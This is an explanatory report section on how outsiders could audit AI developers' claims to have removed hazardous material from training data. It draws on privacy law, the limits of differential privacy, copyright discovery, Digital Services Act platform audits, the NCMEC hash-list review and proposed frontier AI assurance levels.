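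Government reviewers with the right clearances are the obvious people to inspect the data. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. Their published agreements with developers concern models, so a search of training data would require a new agreement. The reviewers could search the data on the developer's premises, using their own list of hazardous material. They could then publish only a general conclusion, such as whether they found material that should have been removed, though the public would have no way to check it.

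Experts can sometimes turn secret knowledge into instructions that are safer to share. In 2025, the US National Nuclear Security Administration did this to help Anthropic detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency supplied risk indicators that Anthropic could use outside classified systems, and Anthropic built and tested a classifier based on them. Similar indicators could guide a search of training data, but they would probably miss some documents that the full classified list would catch, because the agency would have to leave out the most revealing ones.

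As a more lasting solution, biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by risk, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open. Only vetted users could work with the small part that would most help someone design a dangerous pathogen, such as measurements of how particular mutations make a virus spread more easily. If a database labeled each record with its grade, an auditor could check for restricted records without a secret list, much as outsiders can check the viruses excluded from Evo 2. But the grades would mainly help with new, structured data. They would do little for the papers and web pages that a language model learns from, because those have no labels and many copies are already public.

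### Personal data and European law

A training corpus contains names, addresses, medical stories and political opinions from millions of people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), searching it counts as processing personal data, even if nobody reads the results. The GDPR allows such a search only if the auditor has a legal basis for it.

Which basis applies depends on who the auditor is. A regulator can usually rely on its public duties, and a developer can rely on a law that requires it to undergo an audit, if there is one. A private auditor would most likely claim a "legitimate interest", which European data-protection authorities assess in three steps:

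1. The interest must be lawful and clearly stated. Checking that a model's training data excludes weapons knowledge should qualify.
2. The search must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interest must outweigh the effect on the people in the data.

An auditor who starts by counting matches and reads only a sample of them is more likely to satisfy the second step than one who asks for a copy of the corpus.

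Data about people's health, religion, politics or sex life is harder to inspect lawfully, because the GDPR bans processing it unless a specific exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't one of them. A search for hazardous biology is bound to turn up pages about patients. Some exceptions cover information that people have clearly made public themselves, and research or substantial public interests with a basis in law. These exceptions fit a public regulator better than a private firm. A law that required audits of removal claims could solve this by stating what auditors may search for, who may read the matches and when they must delete their notes.

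### What noisy counts can and can't protect

Answering queries only with counts hides most personal information, but the counts can still be used to learn about individuals. For example, if a person's name appears in 40 documents, and in one of them alongside a particular disease, those two counts may look harmless but reveal a possible diagnosis. A developer could refuse queries that contain names, but it would have trouble recognising every detail that identifies somebody.

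Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to each answer. Take two corpora, D and D′, that differ by one document. For any answer r, the method must satisfy

P(answer is r, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer is r, given D′)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a document can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11, so an inspector can learn very little from the answer about whether that document is in the data. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.72.

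To protect a count in this way, the developer can add noise with a scale of 1/ε. In 95 percent of cases, the reported number will then be within about 3/ε of the true one. The privacy losses add up over several queries, so an auditor with a total budget of ε = 1 has to divide it among them:

| Number of queries | ε for each | Error in each count (95% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Up to 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | Up to 30 |
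| 1,000 | 0.001 | Up to 3,000 |

More careful accounting can reduce the error when there are many queries, but it does not solve the problem. An error of 3,000 hardly matters for a phrase that occurs 2 million times, but it makes the answer useless for a hazardous phrase in 5 documents.

The auditor could get a more accurate answer by asking how many documents match at least one of the 1,000 phrases, instead of requesting a separate count for each phrase. Because this is a single query, the answer would be within about 3 of the true count. However, it would not show which phrases matched, and the noise would protect single documents rather than people. To hide a person who appears in up to 100 documents, the developer would have to add 100 times as much noise, which would bring the error back up to about 300.

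Differential privacy is a poor fit for rare hazards because it is designed to hide whether any one document is in the data, which is what an auditor looking for a single dangerous protocol wants to know. It works better for publishing general figures, such as the share of documents that a classifier flagged. For rare matches, a few people reading the documents under a duty of confidentiality would learn far more, with little loss of privacy.

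### How copyright plaintiffs inspect training data

Lawyers have already inspected the training data of commercial AI models. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on rules for inspecting the data. Their representatives could examine it at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other networks. They had to identify themselves and sign a confidentiality agreement. They could take notes but not copy training data into them, and the rules restricted recording devices.

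These rules address several of a developer's objections to an audit, because the data stays in the building, competitors learn nothing, and the inspectors make no further copies of copyrighted works. A developer facing copyright suits might still worry that an auditor's notes would become evidence against it. An agreement could limit the audit to hazardous content and require the auditor to destroy notes on anything else, although a court might still order the auditor to hand over whatever remained.

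A separate case in New York shows what can go wrong. OpenAI gave The New York Times and other newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for searching its training data. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. They said OpenAI had recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so they could not use it to trace where their articles had gone into the models. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

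An auditor can prevent most of this with a few terms in the agreement. Neither side should change the machine without the other's consent, and the developer should back up the auditor's work every day to storage that neither side can alter alone. The auditor could also take away a hash of each day's results to check later whether anyone had changed them.

In a dispute over tools, the newspapers also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets, using its own software. Their argument was reasonable, since raw files are slow to search without an index. An audit agreement should require the developer to provide an index.

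Nobody can inspect data that the developer has deleted. OpenAI deleted two datasets of pirated books before it released ChatGPT in 2022, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about why. A developer that removes hazardous documents often has good reason to destroy them. It should at least keep their hashes and a record of when it deleted them, because otherwise an auditor can't tell documents that the filter removed before training from those that somebody deleted afterwards.

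In a privacy dispute over ChatGPT conversations, the newspapers wanted a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The court ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The judges accepted that removing identifying details and restricting access can be enough protection, and they did not let OpenAI choose the evidence. However, the case concerned users' conversations rather than training data, and European courts might weigh privacy differently.

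Inspecting data through a lawsuit is expensive. The New York Times spent $10.8 million on its generative AI lawsuits in 2024, though only part of that went on inspecting data. OpenAI offered $15,000 worth of free queries for testing its models and wanted to share the cost of any more, while the newspapers suing it estimated that they needed $800,000 worth. A safety auditor can't hope to win damages, so somebody else has to pay. If the developer both pays and chooses the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Having developers pay a fee to a regulator that picks the auditor would avoid this.

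The time needed looks manageable. At a minute per document, 150 hours is enough to read 9,000 documents, nearly three times the 3,300 needed in the earlier example, which sampled only the most suspicious documents.

### Three ways to arrange an inspection

An auditor can work at the developer's premises, leave the inspection to a neutral third party, or write a program for the developer to run:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor has to trust |
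|---|---|---|
| Auditor on site | How many documents in a random sample are hazardous, and how serious they are | That the machine holds all the training data |
| Neutral third party | The same, including for material the auditor may not see | The third party's skill and honesty, and that it received all the data |
| Auditor's program, run by the developer | How many documents in the whole corpus the program flagged | That the developer ran the program unaltered on all the data, and that the flagged documents are hazardous |

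Suppose a search finds 40 matches for a weapons-related technique. An auditor on site can read them and report that, say, 6 are working protocols and 34 are news stories. If a third party reads them instead, the auditor can pass on the same finding but can't defend it from personal knowledge. An auditor who only supplied a search program knows just the number of matches, which could mean a serious failure of the filter or none at all.

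A program sent by the auditor can cover every document, and it exposes no personal data beyond the totals. Secure hardware could prove that the developer ran it unchanged on the committed data. But the developer will want to read the program first to make sure it doesn't secretly send data out, and may then learn what the auditor is looking for. A neutral party could read it instead and keep the search terms from the developer, as long as the machine running the program also hides them.

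On-site inspectors can read only a sample of the data, so for biology and hacking, inspection works well alongside an auditor's program that scores the whole corpus. After the program has run, the auditor reads a random sample from each range of scores at the developer's premises. Government specialists would have to take the auditor's place wherever the search involves classified information.

An auditor checking for CSAM must rely on a third party, because only hotline staff and the police can routinely look at the matches. A hotline that sells its services to developers, or depends on their donations, is less neutral than it appears. The auditor could check the hotline's work by having a hotline in another country review some of the same matches, if both countries' laws allow the hotlines to share the images.

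## Audits of content moderation as a precedent

Social media companies make claims similar to AI developers' removal claims. They publish figures on how much harmful content they took down and how little users still see, and outside auditors have checked some of these figures. The auditors have mostly confirmed that a company calculated its figures correctly or followed a procedure, and have rarely checked whether the harmful content was gone.

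### How platforms measure what is left

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates leftover harmful content with a metric it calls prevalence. Unlike prevalence in a corpus, which is a share of items, Meta's metric is a share of views:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes how the company samples views and has people label what each one showed. At least two reviewers label every sampled item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

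Counting views gives more weight to content that many people see. One violating post with a million views counts as much as a million violating posts with one view each. The nearest equivalent for a training corpus is the hazardous share of training tokens, with a repeated document counted each time the model trains on it.

Suppose a platform samples 400,000 views and finds that 100 were of violating content, a prevalence of 0.025 percent. The count of rare events typically varies between samples by about its square root, here 10, so the 95 percent range is about 80 to 120 views, or 0.02 to 0.03 percent. Meta reported the same range for hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021.

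For some rarer violations, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%" of views for terrorist propaganda on Facebook. By the rule of three, a sample of about 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support that limit. Even within the limit, there could be up to 500,000 violating views in every billion.

Meta published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation. It reported acting on 19.8 million pieces of such content on Facebook in the quarter, with a "proactive rate" of 99 percent, meaning that it found 99 percent of that content before a user reported it. This rate can't be used as recall because it excludes content that was never found. If a platform finds 99 images itself and users report one more, its proactive rate is 99 percent whether it has missed ten other images or 10,000. An AI developer that reports only how many documents it removed likewise doesn't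 show how many it missed.

### EY's assessment of Meta's figures

*Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020) reports that Meta promised an outside audit of these metrics in August 2020, chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022. EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and Meta's internal controls over them. One of these controls, according to Meta (2022), is to compute each metric at least twice with separate software and compare the results. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

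EY worked to a standard that accountants call reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as that the figures are correct apart from errors too small to matter. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. Even reasonable assurance covers only what the auditor agreed to examine.

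EY gave no opinion on the most important part, Meta's rules and its "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". A figure could therefore have passed the audit even if Meta's reviewers had labelled a violent video as acceptable, as long as Meta's software counted that label correctly. EY also gave no opinion on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling methods, and warned that different acceptable ways of measuring can produce materially different results.

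In a similar audit of an AI developer, the auditor might check the logs and confirm that the filter removed 10.1 million documents, without reading any of them. This would guard against invented or miscalculated figures, but it would not measure the filter's recall, which is the share of hazardous documents it caught.

### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has since made outside audits compulsory for the largest platforms. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Their main duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine a company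 up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, far more than an outsider can usually get from an AI developer.

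For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why it could not reach one. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative.

The auditor has to provide reasonable assurance, a term that leaves a lot of room for judgement. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the consultancy FTI defines reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. Nobody can convert this definition into a figure such as the 95 percent confidence level of a random sample.

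*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should base their conclusions on samples of actual content. The EU's detailed audit rules already require auditors to justify their sample sizes and sampling methods. The paper distinguishes samples taken before moderation, which show what people upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what users will see. An auditor of a removal claim would similarly want to sample the corpus before and after filtering.

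### What the auditors concluded

The accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits itself, compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
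| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The percentages for opinions on individual duties add up to 100 in each round, so they apparently exclude any duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. Some services had many such duties. Facebook and Instagram, for example, received no overall opinion in 2025 because the Commission was investigating so many of their duties.

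Some auditors said that platforms' public reports did not give accuracy or error rates for automated moderation. Developers usually leave out the same figures when describing their filters. Auditors also often could not tell whether a platform handled harmful content well. In its 2024 audit of X, FTI could not gather enough evidence to judge whether the company handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

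Direct testing sometimes showed that a company was wrong about its own systems. X told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tried it and found it worked worldwide. The discrepancy did not break any rule, but it shows why an auditor should run a developer's filter as well as read a description of it.

Companies were still publishing the third round of Digital Services Act risk reports on 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). FTI, Pornhub's paid auditor, found that the company had failed to comply with its duty to protect minors for the second year running, and rejected its reasons for refusing to verify ages across the whole site. An auditor can therefore find against the company that pays it, though Pornhub did not change its approach. Scott and Jahangir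 caution that the reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

### Breaches in areas that auditors left out

The Commission has repeatedly found problems in areas where auditors had declined to give an opinion. The clearest case is X, formerly Twitter. For the second round, it hired the accounting firm BDO, which reported on 75 duties in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025):

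- BDO gave 51 of them a positive opinion, with or without comments.
- It checked only the design of X's procedures for another 14, because X reported no occasion to use them. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content.
- It did not test the other 10, because the Commission was investigating them.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025), a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists the problems as deceptive design, opaque advertising practices and barriers to researchers. BDO had left 10 duties untested, including those covering all three problems. It had given X a negative overall opinion because of these omissions, but wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

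Researchers' access to data is a less clear-cut case. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access (Bellissens, 2025, *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok*). KPMG found no negative opinions on researchers' access in that year's audits, but noted that limited testing and the Commission's investigations had constrained the audits. Someone who looked only for negative opinions would have seen no sign of a problem.

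As in other cases, first-round auditors gave no opinion on how well AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram assessed and reduced systemic risks. *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (Chávarri, 2026) reports that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. It found that this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

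In these cases, auditors were silent about some of the most serious problems, rather than giving positive opinions that the Commission later overturned on the same duty. A developer could leave a similar gap by publishing an audit of its removal claim that covered its web data but not its licensed data or midtraining.

### Disputes over auditors and benchmarks

The auditors say they leave out duties under investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, adds that they probably also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO has advised auditors to withhold their conclusions in many such cases.

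Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip assessing a duty because it is under investigation. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, although it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. FTI assessed X's handling of systemic risks during an investigation and gave negative opinions on parts of it. This suggests that the other auditors could have done more, though declining to give an opinion is better than giving a positive one without enough evidence.

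X did not act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risks, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry group's advice. Albert suspects that X wanted a more deferential auditor. Changing auditors is lawful, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. But of the 19 services that had been through two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

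Holznagel also objects that auditors let companies set the standard for their own audits. EY and Meta agreed that EY would not give opinions on what the law means, so EY relied on Meta's definitions where Meta had them. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta set its threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

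The auditors have a partial defence, because the EU's audit rules refer to benchmarks used by the company, and much of the Act is vague. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would be more subjective, but thinks a range of views would help to establish what the law requires. The same problem would arise with a removal claim if an auditor accepted a developer's overly narrow definition of hazardous biology.

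The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG specialists in Compact, suggests that auditors could use them as an outside benchmark to challenge a company's choices. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with them. A public definition of hazardous training data could give auditors a similar benchmark for removal claims, as long as it didn't serve as a guide to the hazards.

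### An audit of NCMEC's hash list

The most thorough of these audits covered a list of known abuse material rather than a platform. NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for other businesses, to review its hash list. The reviewers checked all 538,922 images and videos, so their result has no sampling error.

Concentrix (2024) describes the method. Nine moderators worked at a secure NCMEC office from 16 October to 8 December 2023, and each file received two independent reviews against the definition in US federal law. They found 59 exceptions, or about one file in 9,100:

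| Reason for the exception | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the legal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video | 2 |
| Could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days. This is strong evidence that the list contains very few wrong entries, and it partly addresses the worry that a secret list might include lawful images.

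Reviewing every file twice took about 1.08 million reviews, or 3,000 per moderator per working day. The moderators spent 40 to 65 percent of their time reviewing, so assuming eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per review. Videos made up 60 percent of the files. That may be enough time to recognise obvious abuse, but it seems short for judging a borderline case. The moderators also used NCMEC's review system and training, so they might have shared some of NCMEC's assumptions.

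The audit also checked only for files wrongly included in the list. Concentrix could establish that nearly every listed file belonged there, but not how many known abuse images were missing. The audit did not test how well matching software recognises altered copies.

The hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) appears to have had no comparable public audit. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and its members use the database to share digital fingerprints of terrorist content. The consultancy BSR assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights in 2021, but it examined policies and governance rather than relabelling the entries. An audit like Concentrix's would be harder to arrange because the database holds hashes, not the original files. The auditor would have to get the files from the companies that submitted the hashes, and some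 companies may have deleted theirs.

### Why a training corpus is harder to audit

Outsiders can check a platform without its help because they can see much of its content. They can collect posts, report the illegal ones and count how many the platform removes. Holznagel notes that testers did this on a large scale under an earlier German law. Outsiders can't do this with a hidden training corpus, where the closest equivalent is to plant random strings in documents before the developer collects them. That takes far longer and may not work.

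A platform can also measure prevalence again every quarter, so if one sample was too small or badly labelled, the next can be better. Removing a harmful post protects everyone who would have seen it later. But deleting a hazardous document from a corpus after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it, so an audit is most useful before training begins. An audit after training can still show whether the developer's claim was true, but only if the developer has kept the data.

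A stored corpus does have the advantage of staying the same. Posts on a platform appear and disappear while auditors work, so two auditors rarely see the same content. If a developer publishes a commitment to its corpus and keeps the files, a second auditor can check the same documents years later.

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Peers notes. OpenAI will therefore have to commission annual audits covering the service's risks and its compliance with the Act. An auditor might ask about training data when examining how OpenAI reduces those risks, but the Act contains no specific duty to filter that data.

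### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system for auditing the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, including training processes, to verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

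Auditors at the higher levels rely less on what the company gives them and examine the whole organisation, while those at the lower levels mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

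They describe the levels in general terms. For a removal claim, the levels could reasonably demand the following:

| Level | What an auditor of a removal claim would need to do | Nearest existing audits |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the filter's definition, code and test results, and test the finished model | EY's assessment of Meta, for the records only |
| AAL-2 | Also sample the removed and kept documents, rerun the filter and check every data source and training stage | Concentrix's review of every file, and parts of FTI's audit of X |
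| AAL-3 | Also fix the corpus before training and use random checks to link it to the model | None, only research prototypes such as *Training Witnesses* |
| AAL-4 | Also rule out any significant deception, including hidden training runs and undeclared data | None |

The comparisons are loose because none of these auditors examined training data. Concentrix's inspection of the files was near AAL-2, but its task was much narrower than a company-wide audit. Most DSA audits of large platforms are probably closer to AAL-1, since the auditors had a legal right to the data but relied heavily on the companies' documents and definitions.

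AAL-2 is already feasible for a removal claim. Copyright plaintiffs have inspected training data on a developer's premises, and lawyers routinely sample documents that a search rejected to check whether it missed anything. The main obstacles are cost, the law on abuse images and developers' reluctance to give outsiders access to their data. A higher level would require showing that the model was trained on the inspected corpus, which is still a research problem.

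Even AAL-4 would not establish that a filter had caught everything, because an honest developer can still use a poor classifier. An audit report should therefore give the filter's estimated recall alongside the assurance level.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest remedies for the weaknesses in the DSA audits. Auditors would set their own criteria, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under such rules, X could still have replaced FTI but would have had much less to gain by it.
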